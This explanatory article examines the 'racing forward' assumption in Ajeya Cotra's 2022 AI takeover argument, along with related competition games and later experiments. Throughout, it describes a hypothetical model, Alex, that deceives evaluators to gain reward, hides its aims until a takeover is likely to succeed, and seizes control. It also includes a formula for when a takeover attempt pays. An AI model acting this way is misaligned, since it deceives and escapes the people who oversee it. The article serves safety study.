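# The "Racing Forward" Assumption in Ajeya Cotra's 2022 Argument about AI Takeover

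## What Cotra's 2022 post assumes about AI companies

"Racing forward" is one of three assumptions in researcher Ajeya Cotra's July 2022 argument about AI takeover. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control from humanity, possibly by force. The assumption is that AI companies try to train the most powerful models they can and do not pause before those models could defeat all of humanity. Cotra asked what would happen if companies behaved this way, without claiming that they would.

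When she wrote the post, Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. According to the biography on Open Philanthropy's *Ajeya Cotra* page, she joined in July 2016 as a research analyst, worked on AI forecasting, and led the technical AI safety programme for a time. She is now on the technical staff of METR, which evaluates AI models.

### The post and its claim

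Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) appeared on Cold Takes, the blog of her manager Holden Karnofsky, and on forums used by AI safety researchers. It had some influence there. In his report *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, for instance, Richard Ngo borrowed its method of walking the reader through an imaginary training process.

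The central claim is conditional. Misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims differ from what its developers intended, is more likely than not to take over if three assumptions all hold:

- "Racing forward": companies "aggressively attempt to train the most powerful and world-changing models that they can", and do not pause progress short of the point where the models could defeat "all of humanity combined if they were so inclined".
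- "HFDT scales far": one particular training method, applied to larger models and harder tasks, eventually yields AI that can advance science by itself and go on getting more powerful, with no change in the basic approach.
- "Naive safety effort": companies work hard on everyday safety but take only basic and obvious steps against takeover.

Cotra called the claim narrow but strong, and added that she was not confident even of the narrow version.

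The "transformative AI" in the post's title is AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, mainly by greatly speeding up science and technology. In 2022 Cotra thought the world could plausibly develop it in the following 15 to 30 years, with a more than 5% chance that it would arrive within ten.

HFDT stands for human feedback on diverse tasks. Developers first train one large neural network to predict text, video and other data, then to imitate what a person would do at a computer. Next, they give it many kinds of hard tasks, such as writing software, playing games and giving business advice, and reward it based on human judgment and other measures of performance, like a game score. Cotra chose this method because developers already used all its components in 2022. They only needed to make the model bigger and the tasks harder and more varied.

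She illustrated the argument with a story about an imaginary company, Magma, that uses HFDT to train a model named Alex to do everything a human scientist could do from a desk. During the "lab" phase, Alex stays on Magma's servers. Magma then deploys hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to do research in the real world, and the copies eventually seize control.

The story moves much faster than Cotra expected in reality. She often pictured it in the late 2020s, with decades' worth of innovation happening in months once Magma deploys Alex. Her best guess was that progress would be slower, models would be more specialised, and training would continue for years with no clear line between lab and deployment. She kept the abrupt version because it is easier to explain and she did not rule it out. These simplifications are separate from the three assumptions. By her account, a more realistic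 story would reach the same conclusion unless it changed one of those assumptions.

### What companies aim for, and where they do not stop

The racing forward assumption has two parts, and a company has to satisfy both.

One assumption is that Magma is ambitious and wants systems that solve problems in unexpected ways and make world-changing discoveries. It would not be satisfied with a model that only imitates people across many situations or excels only in one narrow field. Cotra supposes that Magma's engineers would consider the training a failure if Alex could not find clever ways to achieve difficult, open-ended goals, so they deliberately include tasks that require long-range planning. A company content to sell a useful, fairly capable product is not racing forward in this sense, even if it is very profitable.

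The other part of the assumption is that Magma keeps improving its models past the danger threshold, where they could defeat humanity if they chose to. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, a plain-language companion to Cotra's argument, Karnofsky defined defeat as AI systems taking control of the world from humans, whether by killing people or only containing them. He also argued that no single system would need to be superhuman, since AIs with roughly human abilities could copy themselves until they outnumbered everyone else or had more resources. Cotra likewise counts the copies of Alex together. The threshold may therefore be lower than the phrase "defeat all of humanity" suggests.

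The threshold concerns only what the models are capable of. A company whose models were powerful enough to overthrow humanity but perfectly loyal would still count as having raced forward. The assumption leaves open whether such models would turn on people, which the rest of Cotra's argument addresses.

The wording is less clear about short pauses. If a company halts for six months just below the threshold and then carries on, it no longer fits the literal definition, because it did pause before the dangerous point. But when Cotra applies the assumption to Magma, she says that Magma did not *stop* improving its models at some earlier level. A six-month halt changes little by itself under that wording. It would matter if the company used the time to find a safer way of training, but that would break the assumption about naive safety effort rather than the one about racing forward. The Magma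 wording seems the better guide to what she meant, since her story depends on whether anyone ever builds a model like Alex.

### Speed and competition

Cotra's definition of racing forward doesn't specify how fast companies move or why, though many readers take the name to mean that companies go as fast as competition allows. The closest the definition comes to speed is the word "aggressively," which describes how hard companies try rather than how soon they finish. A company with no rivals would fit the definition if it spent twenty years building the strongest model it could and never considered stopping. The definition excludes a company that outpaces its competitors but then stops for good below the danger threshold.

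Some careful readers adopted the looser reading early on. *Threat Model Literature Review*, by safety researchers at DeepMind, summarised Cotra's assumption as companies trying to train powerful models "as quickly as possible". This wording adds speed and drops the danger threshold. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* also adds time pressure, but to the safety assumption. Its developers take the obvious precautions as long as these do not materially affect time to market. Cotra's version of naive safety effort has no such condition. Her companies take few steps against takeover because they are not especially vigilant about it.

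Cotra's definition of "racing forward" does not include haste, and assuming that it does can change the conclusions people draw. In the comments beneath the LessWrong copy of *Without specific countermeasures*, a reader, Peter McCluskey, started from that assumption and reasoned that a racing company would favour training it could do quickly. He thought quick training would tend to produce a model that cares about near-term results, so Alex would probably be more short-sighted than the people running Magma. A short-sighted model would be less likely to plot. Cotra gave a fair answer, which was that Magma could reward Alex at once on a best guess and correct the reward later as results came in. This would teach long-range planning without slowing anything down.

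Cotra cites competition as a reason the assumption might come true. She expected that whoever pulled ahead in this technology could gain a drastic economic or military advantage, and that everyone would see this. In a footnote, she considers why Magma would not simply shut Alex down after catching it doing something alarming. Unless Magma had an arbitrarily large lead, she writes, holding back would probably just mean that somebody else deployed a similar system, perhaps a more dangerous one. But a company that raced out of scientific ambition, or because its leaders thought takeover far-fetched, would satisfy the assumption equally well.

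If a company delays a release by two months for extra testing, that is evidence against the claim that companies move "as fast as competition allows," but not against Cotra's assumption. Proof that competition among AI companies had eased would remove one of her reasons for expecting them to race, but it would not show that any of them would stop.

### Who has to race

Cotra's definition of the "racing forward" assumption refers to "AI companies" in the plural, but her story has only one, and the path from training to takeover never depends on a second. So in the story, it would not help for most companies to stop below the threshold if one company able to build Alex did not.

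Cotra qualifies her argument in a note. In her story, Alex has no near equals. If other models almost as intelligent already existed, people might use them to help supervise Alex, and they might do it better than humans could. The danger from one company racing forward may therefore depend on what others have built. Cotra calls this use of other models the most important possible exception to her claim that the argument carries over to more realistic scenarios, though she doubts that anyone could easily turn the idea into a working plan or that there would be much time to try.

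Cotra's reason for taking the assumption seriously is even less specific about who would race. She expected that if enormously powerful AI is possible, "someone - perhaps an authoritarian government" would try to build it. Karnofsky was similarly very skeptical that the whole world would hold back indefinitely, though he could imagine substantial caution and delay if enough people agreed about the risks.

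Cotra's assumption is about AI companies, but her reason for it also covers governments. If every company paused in time and a state programme crossed the threshold alone, the assumption as worded would be false, but the danger would be much the same. Cotra links the reason to the assumption by saying that once someone is racing, "everyone will feel at least some pressure to beat them to it". This is a prediction about how companies respond to a rival, and it needs its own support. It is far easier to believe that someone will try than that companies in general will not pause.

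### How far Cotra believed it

Cotra thought one of her three assumptions, "HFDT scales far," plausible enough to deserve close study. She adopted the other two "not because I believe they are true" but as a starting point for discussing how to reduce the risk. In saying this, she did not claim that they are true or that they are false.

Cotra made this assumption because she had found that conversations about the likelihood of takeover tended to drift into how people would respond to warning signs, or whether they would build such powerful systems at all. Someone who expects companies to stop in time can conclude that takeover is unlikely without examining whether the training method is safe. Assuming that nobody stops keeps the discussion on that technical question. Karnofsky was to relax her assumptions in later posts.

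Cotra's own list of possible remedies includes dropping this assumption. In an appendix, she suggests that developers might train only models that cannot take control from humans, then use those models' advice to make stronger ones safe or to work out how to establish strong international bans on deploying them. A company that did this would no longer be racing forward. The "specific countermeasures" in her title therefore include not training models that could take control, at least until something else changes.

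Cotra thought the racing forward assumption "might end up being accurate". Her impression was that many AI safety researchers hoped or planned for labs to push on until they reached a "dangerous zone", then pause and become more careful. She was "substantially less optimistic". She left most of her reasons out of the post but gave some near the end. Models that look helpful and honest in everyday use could bring enormous humanitarian, economic and military benefits before they became strong enough to try a takeover. Evidence of danger could stay ambiguous, and people would want to interpret it optimistically. AI would also be speeding up research by then, including AI research, which would put every decision under more time pressure. It might take unmistakable evidence to create the will to hold back, and such evidence might never arrive.

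Cotra gave no probability for the racing forward assumption. In the LessWrong comments, she put her personal probability of "doom from AI" at something like 25%. The overall chance of takeover must be at least the chance that all three of the post's assumptions hold, multiplied by the chance of takeover if they do, which she put above one half. If doom and takeover mean roughly the same thing, the chance that all three hold can be no more than about one half, because half of anything larger would exceed 25%. Little can be inferred from this about racing forward alone, which she could have thought quite likely while expecting better safety work or doubting that HFDT would scale. The limit is consistent with her saying that takeover was not inevitable.

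She also thought it possible that people across the world could coordinate to be more careful than the assumption implies. This would probably take a lot of preparation and work, and would be much more likely if people agreed about the risks of racing. That gave her a practical reason to describe a world in which nobody pauses, because if enough people agreed on how it would end, they might be more willing to prevent it.

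## What the assumption does in the argument for takeover

Cotra names the "racing forward" assumption at three points in the story of Magma and Alex, and a footnote about shutting Alex down uses a related idea about rivals. Much of the rest of the argument depends on the "naive safety effort" assumption or on her account of what training rewards. Someone who doubts that companies will race can therefore still accept much of the argument, including the part about deception.

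### From training to deployment

The racing forward assumption first matters when Magma designs Alex's training, which includes many tasks that require long-range planning. Learning to plan makes Alex valuable to Magma, and also lets Alex work out how to look safe. Cotra grants that a company might reach transformative AI by dividing the planning among many specialised models, none of which plans well alone, but she thinks HFDT would very likely produce a single capable planner.

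Alex also comes to understand that it is a machine learning model, how Magma trains it, and what its evaluators know and like. Cotra calls this situational awareness. Alex could gain this awareness from human feedback, from reading, and from doing AI research, which is among the most lucrative jobs Magma has for it. Evaluators might also teach Alex about itself to make it a better assistant.

Magma could try to withhold this information. Cotra attributes its failure to do so to racing forward and naive safety effort together. Censoring everything relevant would sharply reduce Alex's economic value, and a company that isn't especially worried about takeover has little reason to accept that loss. But she also expects a model this intelligent to find subtler clues if Magma removed the obvious ones. Racing forward therefore matters less here than in the choice to train a planner.

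The next step in the argument doesn't depend on this assumption. Human evaluators make mistakes, so Alex will sometimes earn more reward by telling them what they already believe. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably get more reward by hiding the fact. In such cases, a model that is always honest earns less reward than one that is honest or deceptive depending on which earns more. Cotra calls the second strategy "playing the training game". Always being honest could at best match this strategy, and only if Magma removed every training situation in which Alex could see that deception would earn more reward.

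While Alex stays in the lab, flattering its overseers does limited damage, as when students flatter teachers or consultants flatter clients. The stakes rise when Magma deploys copies of Alex to do research on computer chips and AI, which leads to more and better copies. Cotra compares Magma's staff to someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of events up to 2022. The staff can no longer judge individual decisions, so they reward Alex based on crude signs, such as whether profits are rising.

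Cotra uses the racing forward assumption again here to say that Magma does not try to halt Alex's growth in power, and she adds that Magma might not be able to. If it can't, its willingness to stop no longer matters, and the decisions that mattered were the earlier ones to train Alex to this level and release it.

### When a takeover attempt pays

Alex's growing power matters because it affects whether takeover or obedience has the higher expected reward. Humans cannot always give Alex the maximum reward, since training only works if better results earn more. If Alex seized control of its own rewards, it could have the maximum permanently. A successful takeover would therefore bring Alex more reward than continued obedience, and the main deterrent is the chance of failure.

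Cotra makes this argument in words, but a simple formula captures it. Let C be the reward Alex expects from continuing to please humans, T the reward from a successful takeover and F the reward from a failed one, where T is the largest and F the smallest. If p is the probability of success, an attempt pays when

pT + (1 − p)F > C, which is the same as p > (C − F) / (T − F).

Suppose, for illustration, that C is 60, T is 100 and F is 0. Alex then does better by waiting until p, its chance of success, exceeds 60%. Racing forward keeps p rising towards that threshold. If Magma kept its models at a level where p never passed 30%, Alex would never do better by attempting a takeover, even with the same motives.

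The argument doesn't require Alex to care about reward as such. Cotra finds it very plausible that training would leave Alex with a complicated set of other aims, but she thinks freedom from human control would serve most of those aims better too. C, T and F would then measure how well each outcome served them.

### Why Magma answers warning signs with penalties

Under the naive safety effort assumption, Magma responds to bad behavior by aiming for behavioral safety, which means that Alex behaves acceptably in every situation its developers can observe or test. When researchers find a problem, they change the training data or the rewards, train Alex again and test it on new examples. Cotra expects this to eliminate most everyday problems, such as prejudiced answers or deleting a customer's code. A company concerned about safety in general could then feel that releasing Alex was responsible.

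In the post's *Appendices*, Cotra argues that such measures change which behavior earns reward without changing Alex's motive to seek it. Magma might, for example, have better-informed people grade how honestly Alex treats less-informed ones. Alex could work out who the best available graders are and exploit their blind spots. Magma might also stage fake opportunities to hack the scoring system and punish Alex for taking them. This would make Alex warier, but if its own research revealed a security flaw that no human knew about, it could be fairly sure the flaw was not a trap. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, make the compatible point that tests stay informative about deployment only if their designers allow for systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically.

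Suppose Alex tries to seize power too early and Magma catches it. Magma's easiest response is to give Alex a large negative reward, then look for similar behavior to punish. In the illustrative formula, a penalty lowers F. If F falls from 0 to −100, Alex needs an 80% chance of success instead of 60%, and at −900 it needs 96%. Alex becomes more patient, so researchers see fewer warning signs. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, likewise warned that punishing bad behavior and then trusting a model once it stops could train it to evade detection until it can win.

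A penalty might be enough to deter Alex if Alex's chance of success stayed low. Under the racing forward assumption, that chance keeps rising, so the penalty mostly delays an attempt and makes the danger harder to see. Also, if a takeover were swift enough, nobody could impose the penalty.

Magma could instead shut Alex down, but it might not, because competition could make a shutdown extremely damaging, as Cotra says in her footnote about rivals. Karnofsky calls the danger that a less careful rival deploys such a system "inaction risk". The assumption of naive safety effort explains why Magma tries penalties first, and competition explains why it doesn't shut Alex down when penalties look inadequate. A shutdown would be much less damaging for a company that had raced forward without any competitors.

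### Dropping one assumption at a time

If Magma stops below the danger threshold, Alex may still play the training game. Doing so takes some planning ability and situational awareness, which a model could have long before it could defeat humanity. In 2022 Cotra thought existing models had too little of either for her to learn much from experiments on them. She compared the problem to aliens running tests on mice to find out whether human visitors would conquer the aliens.

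Ordinary behavior doesn't reveal whether a model is pursuing a high score or its developers' intentions, because the two usually call for the same actions. Experiments can now separate them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this by changing what models believed. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run and trained copies on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described an automated grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who preferred finishing the task. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

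A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The run included no safety training, and most of the team's tests were short programming tasks, so the results are weak evidence of how often released models do this. But they are good evidence that something close to the training game can grow stronger during training in a model well below the danger threshold. Højmark and colleagues also suspect that safety training could teach such a model what graders want without changing its values, which is Cotra's worry about behavioral safety.

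Whether a model would deceive people is a separate question from whether it could win a takeover. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which podcast host Robert Wiblin says Cotra led with Hjalmar Wijk, assesses motive and means separately for AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust, though METR expected that to change substantially within months. A company that stopped at such a point would still have a model it could not fully trust, but probably not one that could take over the world. Because stopping would not remove the motive, the company would have to keep the model at that level of capability.

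Without the assumption of naive safety effort, Magma still trains a model that could defeat humanity, but tries hard to make sure that it won't. Cotra's conclusion no longer follows, because she never argued that takeover is inherently very hard to avoid. In her appendices, she suggests studying models' internal workings, rewarding honest methods over good results, and having different models check one another. Any of these might fail, but that does not follow from her argument that basic measures are inadequate.

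Karnofsky examined roughly this case and judged the risk "serious but not inevitable". But he also gave Magma between six months and two years to prepare before a rival was likely to deploy transformative AI, so his case only partly tests racing without naive safety effort. The same safety plan would be much harder to carry out if a rival were a few weeks behind. He was also unsure whether AI capabilities would advance in large, sudden jumps, an expectation he saw as central to the views of those most confident of failure.

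If the "HFDT scales far" assumption is false, Magma may never get a model like Alex, however hard it races. It might still reach transformative AI by another method, but the case for takeover would then depend on what that method rewarded.

### How racing could make safety efforts naive

The assumptions of racing forward and naive safety effort partly overlap. Cotra lists stopping below the danger threshold as one of the countermeasures, so a company that stops there because it fears takeover violates both assumptions. A company that stops because it has run out of money violates only the racing assumption.

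Cotra also thinks that if the racing forward assumption proves accurate, the naive safety effort assumption may become "effectively accurate" as the least cautious actors pull ahead. For example, if nine out of ten companies take great care but the tenth skips the expensive checks and builds Alex first, the naive safety effort assumption would be true of the company whose model matters, even though it would be false of most companies.

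The least cautious company's advantage depends on caution taking extra time or reducing performance. Cotra gives one reason to expect this in her appendices. In a method called debate, models argue against each other so that people can judge difficult claims. Even if researchers got debate to work, it might need more computing power or data than plain HFDT, which would put companies under pressure to cut corners. If safer methods were just as fast and effective and needed no more resources, the least cautious company would gain much less by avoiding them.

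Careful companies could also drift toward naive safety by misreading the evidence. Suppose researchers correct each bad behavior they find, and over the years they find fewer. The decline could mean that their methods are working or that models have learned to recognize tests. Magma can't safely check by giving Alex a real opportunity to take over, and Alex might see through a fake one. In an example Cotra borrows from the researcher Paul Christiano, a model could wait to act until someone factored an extremely large number, which would take too much computation to do just for a test. Managers under pressure to race would have strong reasons to prefer the interpretation that their methods are working.

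Cotra says only that this "may" happen and doesn't estimate how strong the effect would be. Even a moderate link noticeably changes the probabilities, as an example with invented numbers (not Cotra's) shows.

Suppose the probability of racing forward is 0.5, and the probability of naive safety effort is 0.7 if companies race and 0.2 if they don't. Both assumptions then hold with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The overall probability of naive safety effort is 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45, so treating the two assumptions as independent would give only 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225.

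Now give "HFDT scales far" a probability of 0.8, independent of the other two, and let takeover have a probability of 0.6 if all three hold. The chance that all three hold and takeover follows is:

- with the link, 0.35 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.168;
- treating racing and naive effort as independent, 0.225 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.108.

Ignoring the link would understate this branch's probability by more than a third. If coordination cut the chance of racing from 0.5 to 0.25 and left the other inputs unchanged, the branch's probability would fall from 0.168 to 0.084.

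Neither figure is the total risk of takeover. AI systems might also take over after a company raced with better safety work or used a different training method, and the example gives no probabilities for those cases. If racing became less likely, the total might fall by less than 0.084, because there could still be some risk if companies did not race.

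## Does competition force companies to race? Arguments from 2022 to 2026

In August 2022, a month after Cotra's post, Karnofsky published the follow-up she had announced. In it, Magma has good reason to think it could build transformative AI within a year, and leads its rivals by six months to two years. Even so, it has to balance the inaction risk from less careful rivals against "action risk", the danger that its own AI causes a catastrophe.

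### What a lead allows

Magma's lead lets it spend some time making its AI safer before there is a serious danger that a rival will deploy first. Without a lead, a rival might deploy first during any month Magma spent on safety. Magma could use the time to check the AI's work more carefully before rewarding it, close security holes that the AI could escape through, and test whether these measures were working. If the tests pointed to a serious threat, Magma would use the evidence to argue for slower development everywhere.

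Magma can also use the time to reduce inaction risk, provided it ends up with powerful AI that is reasonably safe. Its AI could patch the software flaws that a rival's misaligned AI would exploit, or do safety research that Magma then shares with competitors. Karnofsky adds the condition that the safe systems and the people running them must together be at least as powerful as any unsafe systems that others deploy. Since rivals keep improving, Magma has to as well. So even a company that worries about takeover could pass the danger threshold because it fears its rivals, and Cotra's racing forward assumption would then be true of it.

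In later posts he looked for ways to reduce the threat from rivals. He imagined two companies that would each like to slow down but fear that the other won't. They could share safety research, one could take equity in the other, or they could merge, though they would have to be careful to comply with antitrust law. He also imagined an international agency, anything from a private nonprofit to a body backed by treaty, that would track transformative AI projects and try to shut down dangerous ones. In an emergency it might urge governments to suppress a project by cyberattack or the threat of military force. A deal between two companies would not bind a third, so much of the plan depends on the agency and the governments that support it.

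All this assumes that companies gain from being first. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of Cotra's post thought that her racing assumption already pointed to such gains. The commenter reasoned that companies would race to build the first such AI, rather than the best one, probably because they expected large advantages from being first, and took this expectation as evidence that the first AI past some level of capability really would have an outsized impact. The inference is weak because Cotra's companies need not care about being first, and those that do could be wrong about those advantages. Another commenter, replying to one of Karnofsky's posts, doubted that the leading companies had thought this through, since neither DeepMind nor OpenAI seemed to know what it would do with great power in the long run.

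### When building first pays

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, asked whether anyone should want to be first if the winner's AI might destroy everyone. She compared three simple games in which two players, each with ten units of wealth, choose whether to build or to pass.

Her "arms race" includes no risk of extinction. A player who builds loses one unit, but takes ten from the other player if the other passes. A sole builder therefore gains 9 and the other player loses 10. If both build, each loses 1. A single round is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by building whatever the other does (9 beats 0, and −1 beats −10), yet both would do better if neither built.

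In the "suicide race", everything is destroyed if any player builds. A builder loses 11 units, the ten plus the one spent on building, while a player who passes loses at most 10. Nobody who understood the rules would build, even if a rival did.

The "safety-or-suicide race" lies between them. Any building destroys both players' wealth with probability p, and if they survive, the arms race rules apply. A sole builder pays 1, gains 10 with probability 1 − p and loses 10 with probability p, which comes to

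−1 + 10(1 − p) − 10p = 9 − 20p.

If both build, each pays 1 and risks 10, for an expected payoff of −1 − 10p. A player who passes while the other builds loses 10 either way, to the rival or to the catastrophe. One player's expected payoffs are therefore:

| | Other player builds | Other player passes |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −1 − 10p | 9 − 20p |
| Pass | −10 | 0 |

Grace works through p = 0.5, where building alone has an expected payoff of −1. The rules also settle what to do at other values of p. Against a player who passes, building is better if 9 − 20p > 0, which means p below 0.45. Against a player who builds, it is better if −1 − 10p > −10, which means p below 0.9. That leaves three cases:

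- p below 0.45: build, whatever the other player does.
- p between 0.45 and 0.9: do what the other player does.
- p above 0.9: never build.

When p is between 0.45 and 0.9, two players who trust each other can both pass without a treaty, because neither gains by building if the other passes. But a little distrust may be enough to change this. If a player thinks the other will build with probability q, building becomes the better choice once q exceeds 2 − 0.9/p. That threshold is only 20% at p = 0.5 but about 71% at p = 0.7, so players can tolerate much more distrust when the technology is more dangerous.

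The numbers are invented, as Grace points out, and the harm of extinction is not really ten times the cost of research. Suppose the harm to each player is 100 instead of 10, and nothing else changes. Building alone is then worthwhile only if p is below 9/110, or about 8%. The 90% threshold doesn't change, because passing doesn't protect a player from the other's catastrophe. Between those two thresholds, which is most of the range, a player does best by copying the other. Grace reports that the median machine learning researcher in a survey put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%, a range that includes the 8% threshold.

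Real companies can do more than build or pass, so Grace also made a spreadsheet model in which each player divides its effort between capabilities and safety, and some of the safety work helps the other side. In one example, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts all its effort into speed. A player who switches entirely to safety work gives up a 50% chance of finishing first, and half the benefit of that work reaches the rival. The player still does best by working only on safety, because the rival, who will now win, is halfway to a safe AI. Grace doesn't put much faith in the model, but she uses it to argue that plausible changes in the inputs can change the best choice. The example also assumes that the rival uses the safety work, which a hurried rival might not do.

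She also doubts that profit makes a technology unstoppable. Many countries barely pursue human cloning or genetic modification, even without an explicit agreement, although each might gain a competitive edge by doing so. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. These cases are good evidence that competition doesn't always push a technology forward, but weaker evidence about AI, because few of these technologies offered the power over rivals that Cotra expected AI to bring. Nuclear weapons did offer that power, and restraint has limited how many countries have them but hasn't eliminated them.

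### People who race and incentives to race

A company acts on its own estimate of p, the probability of catastrophe, and that estimate may be wrong. Suppose one company puts p at 0.1 and another puts it at 0.6, in the version of the game where extinction is a loss of 10. The first company builds whatever the other does. The second would prefer that neither build, but it expects the first to build anyway, and by its own estimate it would then lose 7 by building and 10 by not building. So both build. One optimistic company is enough to produce this result, unless the other puts p above 0.9.

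Grace anticipated this reply. She allowed that people might build ruinous AI by mistake, or because they cared more about a scientific triumph than about distant harm, and that declining to race may make little sense against an opponent who is mistaken and racing anyway. In that case, she suggested talking to the opponent. If the United States would slow down if not for China, she argued, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. And if AI is bad enough for whoever builds it, good information might largely replace a treaty, just as people need no treaty to stop them eating sand.

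Grace returned to the problem in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (April 2026), where she distinguishes people who are racing from a situation that rewards racing. She imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. In her main analogy, cities hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Grace grants that many people are trying to build AI very fast. She objects when they cite the race as a reason to impose large risks on others or to give up on coordination, because both arguments work only if racing is in the racers' interest.

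Cotra's assumption is about what companies do, so it could hold even if Grace is right about their incentives. Whether racing is in the companies' interest matters more to anyone who wants to prevent it. Better evidence of the danger might stop companies from racing if they are doing it by mistake, but if racing is in their interest, though not everyone else's, evidence alone won't be enough. Somebody would have to change the incentives, for instance through regulation.

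### Karnofsky's case that companies want to race

Deals of the kind Karnofsky proposed in 2022 suit companies that wish they could slow down. By July 2025, he thought too few companies fit that description to matter much. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview Wiblin recorded that month for 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky rejected the idea that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. He argued that too many of them do not believe in the risks, or do not care, and would not slow down even if others did.

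He had joined Anthropic by then, as an adviser on preparing for the risks of advanced AI. He is married to its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, and the family has a large financial stake in the company. He said that people should not simply trust him and should consider his incentives when judging his arguments. His conclusion suits his employer, because if rivals will race regardless, Anthropic can race too without adding much to the problem.

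He argued mainly from what would happen if the worried people left. If Anthropic dropped out, he expected its rivals to be delighted, since they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring people who want to work at the frontier. If everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, he expected only a slight slowdown, mostly from the loss of talent. He would welcome the slower pace but thought the overall effect would be bad. He said his own choice is almost no evidence of what the others will choose, so the moral rule against defecting doesn't apply, just as someone who tries to kill the tigers attacking them in the wilderness isn't defecting in a prisoner's dilemma.

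Wiblin suggested that the dilemma might have been real around 2019 to 2021, when a few companies with worried leaders dominated the field. Karnofsky partly agreed. He thought a mass withdrawal would have slowed progress more at that time, but still only moderately, and that people would have made less use of the extra time. Wiblin also raised the possibility that leaders hide how worried they are. Karnofsky doubted this because he believed he had a fair idea of what the big players say in different settings, though he admitted he would look foolish if everyone turned out to be secretly wishing for a slowdown.

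A writer on the EA Forum proposed a way to check whether competition forces companies to race. Companies that want everyone to slow down, but can't do so alone, should lobby for international limits while going as fast as they can in the meantime. The writer knew of no such lobbying and concluded that the companies may not want a slowdown at all. Several company leaders called for "pacing", or deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development, in 2026. Their calls are evidence against that conclusion, though calling for a slowdown is much easier than pausing.

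In the terms of Grace's game, Karnofsky is describing players who put p very low, or who would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business ever. Competition does not force these players to race, but it does put pressure on cautious companies, which have to decide how to respond to them. His account therefore still includes a good deal of competitive pressure, at least for companies like Anthropic.

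Wiblin's Twitter followers most wanted to know at what level of capability Anthropic would halt. Karnofsky, speaking for himself and not Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours that capability alone would not decide it. He would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, but would see no good reason to stop if he had a strong enough case that the model was safe. In doubtful cases, he would ask whether a pause would move governments and other companies, or whether they would laugh and carry on. A company that followed this rule could easily go past the danger threshold.

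He did think the coordination problem should be solvable if all the leading companies had safety policies and each went ahead only because the others might. They could start by saying openly that they would stop if it weren't for the others. The situation would be different if a couple of companies didn't care about safety.

### An experiment with a two-player race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave in an artificial race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company competing against one other, and in every round both chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately, earning 2.4 units rather than 1 against a Safe rival, and 2 rather than 0.6 against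 an Unsafe one. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Unsafe choices carried a private risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% chance of a setback.

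That 60% version resembles Grace's game with p between 0.45 and 0.9. The expected length is nine rounds. Over that many rounds, if the rival always chooses Safe, a player would earn 59 units by always choosing Safe and about 49, on average, by always choosing Unsafe. If the rival always chooses Unsafe, the player would earn 5.4 units by always choosing Safe and about 27 by always choosing Unsafe. Matching the rival again earns more, at least for players who never change course.

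From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time with a 10% maximum, 55.8% with a 60% maximum and 56.4% with a 90% maximum. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they weren't. Appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict who would choose Unsafe either. The researchers added the 10% group after behaviour in the 60% and 90% groups had differed from their original model's predictions.

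The rival's last move was a better predictor. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. This fits the idea that people match their rivals, but the researchers explored it only after their predictions had failed. In the type of analysis they had preregistered, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

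The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the main analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were estimated to choose Unsafe more often.

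The experiment was very different from the situation AI companies face. Participants played for a few pounds in a session of about 20 minutes, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. Every race had a rival in it, so Fernández Domingos and Han could not compare behaviour with and without competition. The design also left out the choice that matters most for Cotra's assumption, which is whether to halt below the danger threshold. Players chose something closer to how much care to take, since even a player who always chose Safe kept moving forward, only more slowly, and nobody could stop or make a deal with the rival to stop.

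## What AI companies have done since 2023

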